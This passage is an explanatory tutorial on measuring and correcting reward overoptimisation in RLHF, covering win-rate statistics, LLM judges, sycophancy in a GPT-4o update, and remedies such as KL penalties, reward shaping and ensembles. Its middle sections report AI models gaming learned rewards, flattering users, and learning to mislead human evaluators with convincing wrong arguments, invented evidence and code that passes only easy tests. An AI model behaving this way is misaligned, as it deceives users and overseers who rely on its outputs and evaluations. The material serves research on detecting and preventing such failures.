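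The instructions given to labellers also affect the result. When Ouyang and colleagues collected training data, they told labellers to prioritise helpfulness over other aims when they conflicted. In the final evaluations, they told labellers to prioritise truthfulness and harmlessness, because these were what they really cared about. A policy can therefore lose such a comparison on a harmful request even if its reward model learned the training labels perfectly.

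The developer should also decide in advance how to count ties. In Zheng and colleagues' test of helpfulness, judges preferred the PPO-max answer on 44% of prompts and the supervised model's on 30%. If the other 26% were ties, the win rate is 44% when only outright wins count, 57% when a tie counts as half a win, and 59% when the developer drops the ties. Counting a tie as half a win is the safest default. With four wins, two losses and 94 ties, this rule gives a win rate of 51%, while dropping the ties gives 67% and makes two nearly identical models look very different.

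### How many comparisons

If a policy wins a share p of n independent comparisons, an approximate 95% interval on its win rate is

$$p\;\pm\;1.96\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

With an even split and no ties, the 95% margin of error on a win rate is about 10 percentage points for 100 comparisons, 5 for 400, and 3 for 1,000. A policy that wins 56 of 100 comparisons against the SFT model has an interval from 46% to 66%, so it may be no better than the SFT model.

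Several judgements of the same pair are not independent. Five labellers who each judge the same 200 pairs produce 1,000 judgements. If the correlation between two labellers' verdicts on a pair is 0.4, those judgements are equivalent to only about 385 independent ones, and the uncertainty is 5 points instead of 3. For the same labelling budget, using more prompts usually gives a tighter interval than collecting more judgements on each prompt.

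Differences between checkpoints are harder to measure than differences from the SFT model. Suppose the 10-nat checkpoint beats the SFT model in 58% of 400 comparisons, and the 20-nat checkpoint beats it in 62% of another 400. The uncertainty on the 4-point difference is about 7 points, so these results don't show which checkpoint is better. Comparing the two checkpoints directly on 400 prompts would reduce the uncertainty to about 5 points with half as much labelling.

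Choosing the checkpoint with the highest win rate also biases that win rate upward. If four checkpoints are equally good and each has 400 independent comparisons, the highest of the four win rates will be about 2.6 percentage points too high on average, by chance. Testing the chosen checkpoint again on fresh prompts removes this bias.

### Checking the reward score against the result

If the policy's answers score 1.0 higher than the SFT model's on average, the Bradley–Terry formula seems to predict a win rate of 73%. Suppose labellers prefer the policy's answers only 58% of the time. Running the formula backwards gives the score gap that would match their choices:

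$$\ln\frac{0.58}{0.42}\approx 0.32$$

The reward score appears to have overstated the improvement about threefold. With 400 comparisons, the interval on the win rate runs from 53% to 63%, which corresponds to gaps between 0.13 and 0.53, all well below 1.0.

A mean reward gap of 1.0 does not necessarily mean that the reward model predicted a 73% win rate. Suppose the policy's answer scores 4 points higher on half the prompts and 2 points lower on the other half. The mean gap is 1.0, but the predicted win rates are 98% and 12%, which average 55%. An observed win rate of 58% would fit those predictions well. The average is below 73% because the formula that converts gaps to win rates levels off near 100%. Raising a gap from 1 to 4 adds only 25 percentage points to the predicted win rate, while lowering it from 1 to −2 subtracts 61.

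The observed win rate should therefore be set beside the mean of the predictions for the individual pairs:

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\sigma\big(r(x_i,y_i^{\mathrm{PPO}})-r(x_i,y_i^{\mathrm{SFT}})\big)$$

Here σ is the logistic function and r is the raw reward score, before normalising or clipping. If this mean is 73% and people choose the policy's answers 58% of the time, the reward model has scored those answers too highly.

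Sorting the pairs by predicted win rate helps to locate the reward model's errors. If the policy wins only half of the pairs that the reward model predicted it had a 90% chance of winning, those are the answers to read. Repeating the check at each checkpoint shows whether the shortfall grows as the policy drifts, as it did when Stiennon and colleagues optimised their summarisation policy harder.

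### Win rates from the reward model itself

Some published win rates involve no judge other than the reward model. Haque, Islam and Karray (2026), in *Towards Robust Reinforcement Learning for Small-Scale Language Model Agents*, used PPO to train models of 70 to 410 million parameters on stories, news and encyclopaedia articles. They calculated each win rate from the reward model's scores on 200 held-out prompts:

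$$\text{win rate}=\Phi\!\left(\frac{\Delta}{\sqrt{s_{\mathrm{PPO}}^2+s_{\mathrm{SFT}}^2}}\right)$$

Here Δ is the rise in mean score, the two s terms are the standard deviations of the scores, and Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. The largest reported gain was 1.355, with standard deviations of 3.48 and 4.14, which gives 59.9%. The Bradley–Terry prediction for a constant gap of 1.355 is 79%, and the reported figure is much lower because the scores vary widely.

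This formula estimates how often the PPO answer gets the higher score, regardless of the margin. If the PPO answer scored 0.1 higher on every prompt, it would win 100% of the score comparisons, although the reward model would predict that people prefer it only 52.5% of the time. The formula also treats the two answers' scores as uncorrelated, even though both answers respond to the same prompt. If the correlation were 0.5, the estimate would rise from 59.9% to about 64%.

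Such a win rate can show that PPO raised the learned score on prompts outside the training set, but it can't reveal the reward model's errors, because PPO was optimising that model's scores. The reward model also wasn't trained on human comparisons. Haque and colleagues made the rejected texts by cutting passages off partway, shuffling their sentences or pairing a prompt with the wrong continuation. They say human preference studies are still needed.

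Scoring a policy with the reward it was trained to raise is a circular test, so the result is most informative when the policy fails. The mean score fell in eight of the fifteen combinations of model and text, mostly by amounts within the noise, but by 1.043 in one case. PPO had failed to raise even its own training reward in that case, so there was no reason to pay people to compare the answers.

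### InstructGPT's results with people

In the InstructGPT tests, optimising a learned reward produced answers that people preferred. Labellers chose the 175-billion-parameter InstructGPT over GPT-3 in 85% (±3 points) of comparisons, and in 71% (±4 points) when GPT-3's prompt included examples to help it follow instructions.

Both gains include the effect of supervised fine-tuning. Comparing InstructGPT with the 175-billion-parameter SFT model comes closer to isolating PPO's effect. InstructGPT won 73.4% of those comparisons, with an uncertainty of 2 points.

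Ouyang and colleagues also tested whether the policy matched only the preferences of the labellers who had produced its training data. A separate group of labellers preferred InstructGPT to GPT-3 at about the same rate as those labellers did. The researchers also split their labellers into five groups and trained reward models on four groups at a time. These models predicted the choices of labellers in the training groups with 72.4% accuracy, and those of the remaining group with 69.6%.

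The test prompts might have favoured InstructGPT, since customers had written them for earlier versions of it. Ouyang and colleagues therefore ran a second test on prompts that customers had sent to GPT-3, and the results were similar. Labellers also recorded specific faults. On tasks where the answer should use only the supplied text, such as summarising, InstructGPT made up information 21% of the time, compared with 41% for GPT-3. Pleasant wording can improve an overall preference rating more easily than it can improve a count of invented facts.

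The same experiments show why a developer can't reliably infer a direct comparison from two win rates against a shared baseline. A version of GPT-3 fine-tuned on FLAN, a collection of public language tasks, won 29.8% of its comparisons with the SFT model, while InstructGPT won 73.4%. From these two rates, the Bradley–Terry formula predicts that InstructGPT would beat the FLAN model 87% of the time. It won 78% (±4 points). The prediction could be too high because the score gaps between models vary from prompt to prompt.

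These results have limits. The labellers hadn't written the prompts, so they had to guess what each customer wanted. There were only about 40 of them, all contractors whom OpenAI had selected with a screening test. The published comparisons are between finished models, so they don't show how closely the reward score followed people's preferences during training.

### Language models as judges

A language model can judge thousands of pairs of responses in the time a team of people takes to judge a few hundred. Developers often report how frequently the model agrees with people, but two models with the same agreement rate can make very different errors when estimating the win rate.

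Suppose people prefer the policy's answer on 60% of prompts. One judge matches their choice 80% of the time, whichever answer they prefer. Another matches it 90% of the time when they prefer the policy's answer and 65% of the time when they prefer the other answer, perhaps because it is biased toward the policy's style.

| | First judge | Second judge |
|---|---|---|
| Overall agreement with people | 80% | 80% |
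| Win rate it reports for the policy | 56% | 68% |
| Win rate according to people | 60% | 60% |

Random errors pull the win rate towards 50%, so the first judge understates the improvement. The second judge overstates it, and collecting more comparisons would not correct its 68% figure.

A few hundred pairs with human labels are enough to estimate a judge's two error rates and correct its win rate for them. The second judge chooses the policy's answer in 90% of the pairs where people prefer it and in 35% of the pairs where they don't. Its uncorrected win rate for the policy is 68%, so the corrected rate is (0.68 − 0.35)/(0.90 − 0.35), or 60%. The labelled pairs should come from the same models and prompts as the test, because the error rates may change as the policy drifts. Sampling error in the estimated error rates also widens the interval around the corrected win rate.

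As with reward models, disagreement between people limits how often a judge can match individual verdicts. Whether its errors favour one model matters more.

*Understanding the Effects of RLHF on the Quality and Detectability of LLM-Generated Texts* (Xu and Zubiaga, 2025) gives a recent example of the problem with length. A GPT-4 judge compared three versions of Llama-7B with a GPT-4 Turbo reference model on the 805 instructions in AlpacaEval 2.0. The untuned model won 1.1% of the comparisons, the SFT version 9.4% and the PPO version 20.6%. The rise from SFT to PPO is far too large to be sampling noise.

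The PPO answers were also the longest. When asked which soil suits a cactus, the SFT model recommended well-drained sandy loam with plenty of compost or manure. The PPO model repeated this almost word for word, then added advice on watering and sunlight. The reference answer recommends a mix of sand and perlite with peat or coir, so PPO added detail without correcting the advice. A reader could reasonably prefer either version. The share of distinct word sequences fell from 0.24 after SFT to 0.18 after PPO, though length may explain part of the drop, since longer texts repeat more.

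The evidence is also partly circular. According to Xu and Zubiaga, language models imitating people supplied the preferences used to train the reward model, and another language model judged the result. Any biases the judge shared with those models would raise the win rate, whether or not people liked the outputs those biases favored.

A length-controlled win rate is meant to remove the effect of answer length on the judge's choices. The developer fits a regression that predicts the judge's choice from which model wrote each answer and the difference in length, then calculates the win rate for a length difference of zero. Suppose the policy wins 68% of pairs when its answer is much longer and 52% when the lengths are similar. The raw win rate may be well above 60%, but the length-controlled win rate will be close to 52%.

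If people value the added detail in longer answers, the length-controlled figure understates the improvement. It is also unreliable when one model's answers are nearly always longer, because there are few pairs of similar length to estimate the adjustment from. Reporting the raw and controlled figures with the mean answer lengths shows how much the adjustment changes the result.

A judge may also favour text that resembles its own. In Xu and Zubiaga's test, this bias would probably have helped the GPT-4 Turbo reference and lowered all three Llama win rates. The bias is more serious when the judge or a closely related model also supplied the training answers or preferences, because the policy was then trained towards the judge's own style. Using a judge from another developer reduces the risk, but different models can share tendencies, so a sample of human verdicts is still necessary.

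### When people approve wrong answers

Human judgments can also be wrong, and a policy may learn to exploit those errors. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, using tasks with known answers so they could measure approval and correctness separately.

In the reading task, a model answered a question about a passage of roughly 5,000 tokens by choosing between two options and arguing for its choice. The researchers trained Llama-2-7B with PPO against two reward models, one trained on people's verdicts on similar arguments and the other on Chatbot Arena votes. In the programming task, a 7-billion-parameter coding model received a reward if its program passed the two easiest tests for the problem. This reward imitated how people check code, and its correlation with the evaluators' verdicts was 0.59, compared with 0.49 for true correctness.

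The evaluators were 35 experienced readers and 10 students with programming experience. For each task, they judged answers to 250 questions, given by the models before and after PPO. They had three minutes for each reading question and ten for each program, which they could check by writing and running their own tests. They didn't know which model had produced an answer, never saw the same question twice, and earned more for correct verdicts.

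| Task and reward | Rise in approval | Wrong verdicts, before and after PPO | Wrong answers approved, before and after PPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, task-specific reward model | 6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Reading, Chatbot Arena reward model | 9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programming, two easiest tests | 14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

Correctness hardly improved in any of the three cases. The last column covers only questions that both models got wrong, so a change in difficulty can't explain the rise. After PPO with the task-specific reward, the evaluators did worse than chance.

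Lack of effort doesn't explain the result either. Evaluators used the full three minutes on the reading questions, and spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs than on the untrained model's (558 seconds against 540). Between 71% and 90% of the evaluators, depending on the set-up, made more errors after PPO. The trained reading model argued more consistently for its wrong answers and invented more convincing evidence. The trained coding model wrote programs that were hard to follow but passed the simple tests evaluators tried. One of these programs passed every test an evaluator wrote but only 26.8% of the benchmark's tests, while the untrained model's program for the same problem passed 58.3% of the benchmark's tests.

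When Wen and colleagues trained against true correctness, the models became more accurate and misled evaluators far less often, which suggests that the reward caused the misleading behavior. But a later re-examination of the code found an unreported problem with the reading experiments.

Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2026), in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, found that the training code cut each story to about 480 tokens. Using GPT-4o, they estimated that 86–88% of the shortened stories lacked the information needed to answer the question. The reward model's input did not include the story. Since the policy usually lacked the information to find the right answer and the reward model could not identify it, persuasive writing was almost the only thing left to reward. In their own reruns, the policies gave the same letter, A or B, about 98% of the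 time.

They then repeated the Chatbot Arena version with a newer Llama model and step-by-step reasoning, and gave both the policy and the reward model the full story. The reward rose as before, but this time accuracy rose too, from 49% to 72%. When they shortened the stories again and kept the other changes, accuracy stayed near chance but didn't fall as the reward rose. They took this to mean the exploitation had disappeared. But their definition of exploitation requires accuracy to fall, and Wen and colleagues had reported accuracy that barely changed.

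The LessWrong forum version of this critique, *Do language models really learn to mislead humans via RLHF*, includes a reply from the original researchers. They say that common training frameworks shorten inputs and that many companies lack the computing power to avoid this. They also say they withheld the passage from the reward model to imitate people who don't have time to check a long document. This reason is somewhat persuasive, since few people could read 5,000 tokens in three minutes. But a policy that can't see the relevant text can't learn to answer correctly, so the reading experiments don't show what PPO does when honest improvement is possible.

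The criticism is weaker for the programming result. The experiment's code shortened roughly a third of the problem descriptions and limited programs to 384 tokens, which may have encouraged dense code, but Chandna and colleagues would be "somewhat surprised" if this explained most of the effect. They didn't repeat the human study for either task, so their work doesn't overturn the measured rise in evaluators' errors. It is still unclear how often ordinary training produces a policy that has this effect.

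A developer can check how often raters miss errors by including prompts with known answers and reporting how often people approve wrong ones. The precision of this rate depends on the number of wrong answers. If a model gets half of 250 questions wrong, the rate is based on 125 answers and its uncertainty is about 9 percentage points. Experts can also judge a sample of the pairs without a time limit. If they favour the policy much less than the timed raters do, part of the win rate comes from faults that the timed raters had no time to find.

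### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

In late April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, one of the models behind ChatGPT, and withdrew it within days because it had made the model sycophantic, meaning too ready to flatter users and agree with them. According to the newsletter Interconnects, OpenAI's extensive tests of the update had included capability benchmarks, safety evaluations, expert testers and A/B tests, which gave the new version to a small set of users and measured how long they used it and how they rated it.

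OpenAI later wrote that the offline evaluations "generally looked good" and that users in the A/B tests seemed to like the model. Some expert testers had been uneasy about its changed tone and style. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* quotes OpenAI's admission that it had no deployment evaluations tracking sycophancy, although staff had discussed the risk for some time.

Larger A/B tests might not have solved the problem. Ten thousand ratings would have narrowed the uncertainty to about one point, but they would still have measured whether people enjoyed an answer when they read it. OpenAI's first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), says the company "focused too much on short-term feedback" and didn't fully account for how people's use of ChatGPT changes over time. The later account adds that user feedback can favour agreeable answers and probably amplified the shift.

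These accounts are evidence about the tests, whatever training method produced the update. A flattering answer can win a fair, blinded comparison because the rater likes it. Finding the fault requires prompts where flattery produces a bad answer, such as those in which a user is confidently wrong or asks for approval of a bad plan. The developer then counts how often the model goes along with the user, instead of asking which answer people prefer.

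### Preferences that an average conceals

Xiao, Li and colleagues (2024) argue in *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF* that standard RLHF can nearly erase minority preferences, even if the reward model represents people's preferences perfectly. They call the extreme case preference collapse.

Suppose 51% of people prefer one answer and 49% prefer another. An accurate reward model scores the first answer 0.04 higher. With no KL penalty, the policy that maximises the reward gives the first answer every time. With a penalty, the outcome depends on β and the reference model. If the reference model gives the two answers equally often, the optimal policy gives the first one 69% of the time at β = 0.05 and 98% of the time at β = 0.01. If preferences split 70–30 instead, the optimal policy at β = 0.05 gives the less popular answer about once in 23 million responses.

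Setting β to 1 fixes the exaggeration but leaves a bias towards the reference model. If the reference model gives the first answer 90% of the time, the optimal policy for the 51–49 split gives it just over 90% of the time. Stopping PPO early doesn't change that optimal policy.

Xiao and colleagues replace the KL penalty with a reward for varied output, −ln π(y|x). The best policy then gives each answer with probability proportional to e raised to its reward score, which reproduces the 51–49 split exactly. For real language models, they restrict this reward to responses that resemble natural text. In their PPO experiments, the KL divergence between the policy and the preferences implied by the reward model fell from 2.23 to 1.57 for Llama-2-7B and from 1.16 to 0.68 for OPT-1.3B. These figures measure how closely the policy matches the reward model, so they don't show that the new policies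 represented people's preferences better.

An average win rate can favour the policy that has collapsed. Suppose 70% of users always prefer brief answers and 30% always prefer detailed ones, and the SFT model gives each kind half the time. One new policy is always brief, and another is brief 70% of the time. Counting two answers of the same kind as a tie, worth half a win, gives these win rates against the SFT model:

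| Policy | Users who prefer brief answers | Users who prefer detailed answers | All users |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always brief | 75% | 25% | 60% |
| Brief 70% of the time | 60% | 40% | 54% |

A developer who looked only at the last column would pick the first policy and not notice that 30% of users no longer got the answers they liked.

Matching the split isn't always the right aim. If 30% of labellers choose a false answer by mistake, a policy shouldn't give that answer 30% of the time. Even for matters of taste, varying the answers at random serves people poorly. The always-brief policy gives 70% of users what they want. The matched policy does so only 58% of the time, because it often gives brief answers to people who want detail and vice versa. Asking users what they want, or inferring it from the conversation, would work better than either policy. After withdrawing the GPT-4o update, when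 ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users, OpenAI wrote that "a single default can't capture every preference".

To detect such a loss, the developer has to record who made each judgement and calculate win rates by group as well as by type of prompt, which requires a larger test. If a group makes up 30% of the labellers in a test with 400 comparisons, its win rate is based on about 120 comparisons and has an uncertainty of 9 percentage points. If the groups aren't known in advance, the developer can have several people judge the same pairs to see whether a 60% win rate reflects a mild preference that most people share or a strong one that divides them.

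## Correcting a run in which reward and preference have separated

When the reward score is still rising but labellers like the answers no better, or like them less, more training against the same reward will probably widen the gap. Going back to an earlier checkpoint takes almost no work. Changing the penalty or the shape of the reward requires another PPO run, and using a more robust reward model requires training that model as well. Collecting new human comparisons is usually the most expensive remedy, but it adds information about what people prefer, which the other remedies don't.

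### Going back to an earlier checkpoint

A developer who has tested several checkpoints on people can keep the best one. An early policy is also a better starting point for later repairs than an overoptimised one. In *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025) trained policies over four rounds, with a new reward model in each. Policies that restarted from the supervised model improved every round, while those that continued from the previous round's policy overoptimised early and never recovered. Their average gold reward stayed at or below zero in the last two rounds. Wolf and colleagues attribute this to falling entropy, which left the policy with too little variety to find better answers.

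An automatic rule can also stop a run before it goes far past its peak. In *EvalStop*, Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2026) propose one for companies that run many customers' training jobs on shared processors. The software scores each job at intervals on an outside evaluation, stops the job if its score falls twice in a row, and keeps the best checkpoint. They report that it stopped 99.3% of overoptimising jobs and 1.5% of healthy ones, and that 98.3% of the jobs it stopped were overoptimising.

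These figures come from simulated jobs, not trained models. In 60% of the simulated RLHF jobs, evaluation scores peaked between 55% and 75% of the way through and then declined, while in the rest they kept rising with some noise. The 98% therefore shows that the rule can recognise a simulated peak and decline, but not how often real evaluations follow that pattern.

The simulator is more useful for comparing stopping rules. Stopping every RLHF job at a fixed point cut off 64.5% of the healthy ones, and waiting for the training loss to level off caught only 38.3% of the overoptimising ones. Scoring jobs at every 5% of progress saved 24% of the planned computing time, but scoring them at every 30% saved less than 1% because few evaluations were left after the peak.

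Human tests are noisy enough to trigger such a rule by chance. If the true win rate has levelled off, three independent tests come out in falling order one time in six, and a series of six tests contains three in a row in that order about half the time. A false trigger does little harm on a plateau, because the rule keeps the best checkpoint, but it could end a training run that is still improving slowly.

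Early stopping leaves the reward model unchanged. The developer gets the best policy that the flawed reward could produce while preference was still rising, but in the next run with the same reward model, reward and preference will separate at about the same point.

### Raising the penalty and reshaping the reward

Fu, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Reward Shaping to Mitigate Reward Hacking in RLHF*, raised the KL penalty coefficient β from 0.01 to 0.1 while training Gemma2-2B with PPO. The final reward score was lower, but the win rate against the supervised model, as judged by DeepSeek-V3, was higher. This fits the earlier finding that a KL penalty acts much like early stopping.

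A larger KL penalty reduces reward hacking, but it also gives up some real improvement. *Adversarial Reward Auditing for Active Detection and Mitigation of Reward Hacking* (Beigi, Jin and colleagues, 2026) measured both effects on Llama-3.1-8B. Plain PPO raised the helpfulness score from 44.8 to 79.2, but it also raised the sycophancy rate from 34.1% to 67.6% on a test of whether a model keeps to correct answers when users disagree. With a KL penalty, helpfulness was 70.1 and sycophancy was 53.8%, so the penalty removed 26% of the added helpfulness and 41% of the added sycophancy.

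Fu and colleagues' own method changes the shape of the reward. It subtracts the score of a reference answer to the same prompt and passes the difference through the logistic function:

$$r_{\mathrm{RL}}=\sigma\big(r(x,y)-r(x,y_{\mathrm{ref}})\big)$$

The transformed reward is the reward model's predicted probability that people would prefer the policy's answer to the reference answer. It lies between 0 and 1 and rises fastest when the two answers score the same, which is roughly where training starts. Widening the score gap from 0 to 1 raises this reward by 0.23. Widening it from 4 to 8 raises it by only 0.018, which at the paper's β of 0.005 offsets the KL penalty on 3.5 nats of drift. The raw score would have risen by 4, enough to offset the penalty on 800 nats. The policy therefore gains little from pushing scores to extremes, and the value model has a narrower range of rewards to predict.

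Each policy trained for one pass through the prompts, and DeepSeek-V3 then compared its responses with the supervised model's on AlpacaEval 2.0. Plain PPO had a length-controlled win rate of 0.1%, and PPO with the reshaped reward had 70.8%. Rescaling the score between its running minimum and maximum gave 67.0%. Clipping it to within one standard deviation of its running mean gave 0.0%, probably because the upper limit rises with the scores.

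The gap between 0.1% and 70.8% overstates what a careful developer would gain, because it compares policies at the end of a fixed run. Fu and colleagues acknowledge that their method had little effect on the best checkpoint. It mainly keeps the policy good for longer, so a developer can slightly miss the best stopping point without losing much quality. Qwen3-4B-Base, one of four models they tested, didn't collapse even with the raw score. To check the automatic judges, two of the researchers labelled 200 pairs from a run with the reshaped reward. They put the policy's win rate at 70.0% and 71.5%, close to the judge's 68.5%.

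A developer can use the failed run to choose a target reward score, then constrain the next run to meet it. Moskovitz and colleagues proposed this approach, constrained PPO, in 2023, and *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization* (2025) describes a version for a single learned reward. The developer first trains without a KL penalty and finds the reward score at which the gold reward peaks. In the next run, PPO keeps the policy as close as possible to the reference model while bringing the average score to that value. An adjustable weight on the reward rises while the average is too low and falls when it is too high. If people replace the gold model, they have to evaluate several checkpoints to find the peak. The constraint also applies only to the average, so a few responses with extremely high scores could still offset many poor ones.

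Another option is to measure drift differently. In the earlier example of a rare, enormous scoring error, the policy produced a one-in-a-million response 0.5% of the time, at a KL divergence of only 0.038 nats. The chi-squared divergence,

$$\chi^2(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})=\sum_y\frac{\big(\pi(y)-\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)\big)^2}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)},$$

is about 25 for the same policy. It is also about 25 in the one-in-a-trillion version, where the KL divergence was far smaller still. A penalty on chi-squared divergence would therefore register both.

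*Correlated Proxies* (2024) uses this divergence to bound the true reward. Suppose the score and the true reward have a correlation c on the reference model's answers, and measure both in standard deviations. If training raises the score by g, the true reward changes by at least

$$\frac{g-\sqrt{(1-c^2)\,\chi^2}}{c}$$

The square root is the largest gain that can come from the part of the score unrelated to true reward. With a correlation of 0.8, a gain of 2 in the score at a divergence of 9 means a true gain of at least 0.25. For the same gain in score at a divergence of 16, the bound is −0.5, so the answers may have become worse. But chi-squared divergence is hard to estimate for long text. A response with a log-ratio of 20 nats adds a term of about 485 million to the average, so a few samples can dominate a batch's average.

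Wang and colleagues object that constraining the policy can suppress useful improvement without settling what the policy should optimise. An example with two answers supports their objection. Suppose the reward model scores a wrong answer 2.0 and a right one 1.0, and the reference model gives them equally often. The optimal policy gives the wrong answer 73% of the time at β = 1 and 55% at β = 5. No positive β brings this below 50%. The logistic reward also favours the wrong answer because it preserves the order of the scores.

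### Making the reward model harder to exploit

An ensemble scores each answer with several reward models, in the hope that they make different mistakes. *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (Coste et al., 2023) studies three ways to combine the scores into a reward that PPO can maximise: the mean, the minimum, and the mean less a penalty for disagreement. Suppose three models score one answer 4.0, 1.0 and 1.0, and all score another 1.8. The first answer has the higher mean, 2.0 to 1.8, but the second has the higher minimum, 1.8 to 1.0.

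None of these rules helps if all three models score the same thing too highly. Eisenstein and colleagues concluded in 2023 that ensembles reduce exploitation but don't eliminate it, and Fu and colleagues note in their review of the field that correlated errors can persist.

Later comparisons are mixed. In Beigi and colleagues' test, the sycophancy rate was 67.6% with plain PPO and 49.8% with an ensemble, but helpfulness fell from 79.2 to 66.9. Wang and colleagues compared the highest gold reward each method reached with a 0.5-billion-parameter policy. Plain PPO reached 1.20, an ensemble mean 0.94, and an ensemble with a disagreement penalty 1.00. The method from *InfoRM* (2024), which trains the reward model to discard information irrelevant to human preferences, reached 0.87. These remedies may still have slowed the decline after the peak, but a developer who chose the best checkpoint would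 have done better with plain PPO.

Ensembles are also slow. Fu and Xue (2026) found in *UMM-RM* that scoring a batch with four reward models took 4.04 times as long as with one. Weight averaging avoids this by averaging the parameters of several reward models into a single network. In Fu and colleagues' test, averaging five models gave a length-controlled win rate of 60.7% after one pass, where plain PPO had collapsed.

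UMM-RM gets its variety from within one model. Fu and Xue copy parts of the network into eight "experts", train them on preference data and merge them back into a network of ordinary size. Training takes about twice as long as for an ordinary reward model, but scoring takes no longer. In PPO runs with TinyLlama-1.1B, the gold score still fell after its peak, but it ended well above the score reached with the ordinary reward model. With GPT-4.1 nano as judge, the best UMM-RM policy won against the supervised model on 36.4% of prompts and lost on 29.3%, a win rate of 53.6% with ties counted as half. The gold model was trained on the same preference data as the reward models being tested, so its scores would not reveal errors that came from those data.

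In a best-of-N test with up to 405 samples, Li and colleagues found that the gold score kept rising with *APLOT*, their adaptive-margin reward model, but levelled off or declined with several others. In their PPO test, the policy trained with *APLOT* averaged 58.55 across nine benchmarks of knowledge, reasoning and coding, compared with 56.94 for a policy trained on a strong public reward model and 55.68 for the supervised model. The higher average is some evidence of better general ability, but it doesn't show that people preferred the answers.

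Beigi and colleagues search for the reward model's weaknesses before the main run. They train one policy, the Hacker, to get high scores by exploiting the reward model, and a classifier, the Auditor, to distinguish the Hacker's answers from those that people preferred. The Auditor uses the reward model's internal activations to estimate the probability that an answer is genuine. During PPO, they multiply each reward score by a power of this probability. With a power of 1, an answer with a score of 4.0 and a 0.1 probability of being genuine receives a reward of 0.4.

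On Llama-3.1-8B, sycophancy fell to 36.4%, close to the supervised model's 34.1%, and helpfulness stayed at 78.6. Retraining the reward model on the Hacker's answers, without the Auditor, gave sycophancy of 43.1% and helpfulness of 70.4. The multiplication needs a sensible zero point, because a suspicious answer that scores −4.0 would rise to −0.4 and so be rewarded for looking suspicious. The method is also limited to exploits that the Hacker discovers and the training data can expose.

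Few of these results involved human judges.

| Test | What judged the PPO policies |
|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues, ensembles and *InfoRM* | another reward model only |
| Wolf and colleagues, repeated retraining | another reward model only |
| Fu and Xue, UMM-RM | another reward model and GPT-4.1 nano |
| Li and colleagues, *APLOT* | benchmarks only |
| Beigi and colleagues, Auditor | automatic measures, GPT-4 and GPT-4o |
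| Fu and colleagues, reshaped rewards | language models, with 200 pairs checked by two of the researchers |

### Collecting new comparisons

Asking people to compare the current policy's answers addresses the cause of overoptimization, because it gives the reward model data on the kinds of answers it would otherwise have to score by extrapolating. If PPO has learned to add a useless closing paragraph, labellers can prefer answers without it, and retraining the reward model on those comparisons lowers the score for adding it.

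Some of the pairs used to train the reward model should compare the current policy's answer with one from an earlier checkpoint or the supervised model. If the policy adds the same paragraph to every answer, two samples from that policy both contain it, and any bonus for it cancels in the difference between their scores, so the reward model can't learn from that pair whether the paragraph deserves a bonus.

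The best evidence for refreshing the data comes from Wolf and colleagues' simulation. They used a 410-million-parameter policy, reward models of 70 and 160 million parameters, and a 7-billion-parameter gold model in place of labellers. In each round, they collected comparisons on 1,000 instructions and ran 6,000 PPO steps. In the first round, the gold reward fell below zero once the policy was more than about 200 nats from the supervised model, but by the fourth round it stayed positive even beyond that distance.

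More data can't fully explain why the collapse didn't happen. One set of runs trained each reward model only on the latest comparisons, so the fourth round used no more data than the first, yet these runs also avoided the collapse. Pooling the comparisons from every round worked better, especially between 50 and 200 nats. Sampling a fixed number of comparisons from all the rounds did only slightly better than using the latest set, which suggests that much of the advantage of pooling came from having more data. The compute needed to train the reward model on pooled data grows in proportion to the number of rounds.

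In Wolf and colleagues' experiments, gains became small after three rounds, and some overoptimization remained after four. They didn't test different intervals between rounds, and Bai and colleagues didn't compare their weekly schedule with any other. Instead of retraining on a fixed schedule, a developer can periodically have people judge a few hundred pairs of responses from the current policy, and retrain the reward model when its accuracy on those pairs falls clearly below its accuracy on the older data.

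Refreshing the preference data requires labellers, a new reward model and another PPO run. It also can't correct errors that labellers share, such as approving wrong answers that are flattering or persuasive.

### A run from diagnosis to retest

In this invented example, a team trains a household-advice assistant with β at 0.02. Labellers compare each of four checkpoints with the supervised model on 400 prompts. The predicted win rate is the average of the reward model's predictions for the individual pairs.

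| KL from the reference, in nats | Gain in score | Predicted win rate | Human win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.8 | 64% | 58% |
| 10 | 1.2 | 71% | 62% |
| 20 | 1.7 | 78% | 60% |
| 40 | 2.3 | 84% | 49% |

The human win rate falls by 13 points between 10 and 40 nats, more than the 7-point uncertainty on that difference. The team stops the run and retests the 10-nat checkpoint on 400 fresh prompts, and it wins on 61% of them. The team can deploy that checkpoint while looking for the cause.

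At 40 nats, the reward model gives the policy at least a 90% chance of winning on 200 of the prompts, but the policy wins only 95 of them. Most of the losing answers end with a list of general safety tips, as do 4% of the supervised model's answers and 83% of the policy's. When the team adds such a list to 200 supervised answers, the score rises by 0.9 on average, but labellers prefer the original 64% of the time. The lists therefore account for about 0.7 of the 2.3-point gain in score.

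Next, the team tries a larger penalty, with β at 0.06. The new run settles just under 10 nats and wins 61% of 400 comparisons, no better than going back to the earlier checkpoint. The reward model still adds 0.9 for a list.

The team then collects 2,000 comparisons on training prompts. Half compare two answers from the 40-nat policy, and half compare one of its answers with one from the supervised model. The team keeps 400 comparisons for testing and trains a new reward model on the rest plus the original data. Accuracy on the 400 test pairs rises from 52% with the old reward model to 65% with the new one. Accuracy on the original test set stays at 70%, and the bonus for a list falls from 0.9 to 0.1.

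PPO restarts from the supervised model, with the new reward model and β reset to 0.02. The new reward model's scores may be on a different scale, so the two runs are compared by human win rate.

| KL from the reference, in nats | Gain in score | Predicted win rate | Human win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.7 | 62% | 59% |
| 10 | 1.0 | 67% | 64% |
| 20 | 1.4 | 73% | 68% |
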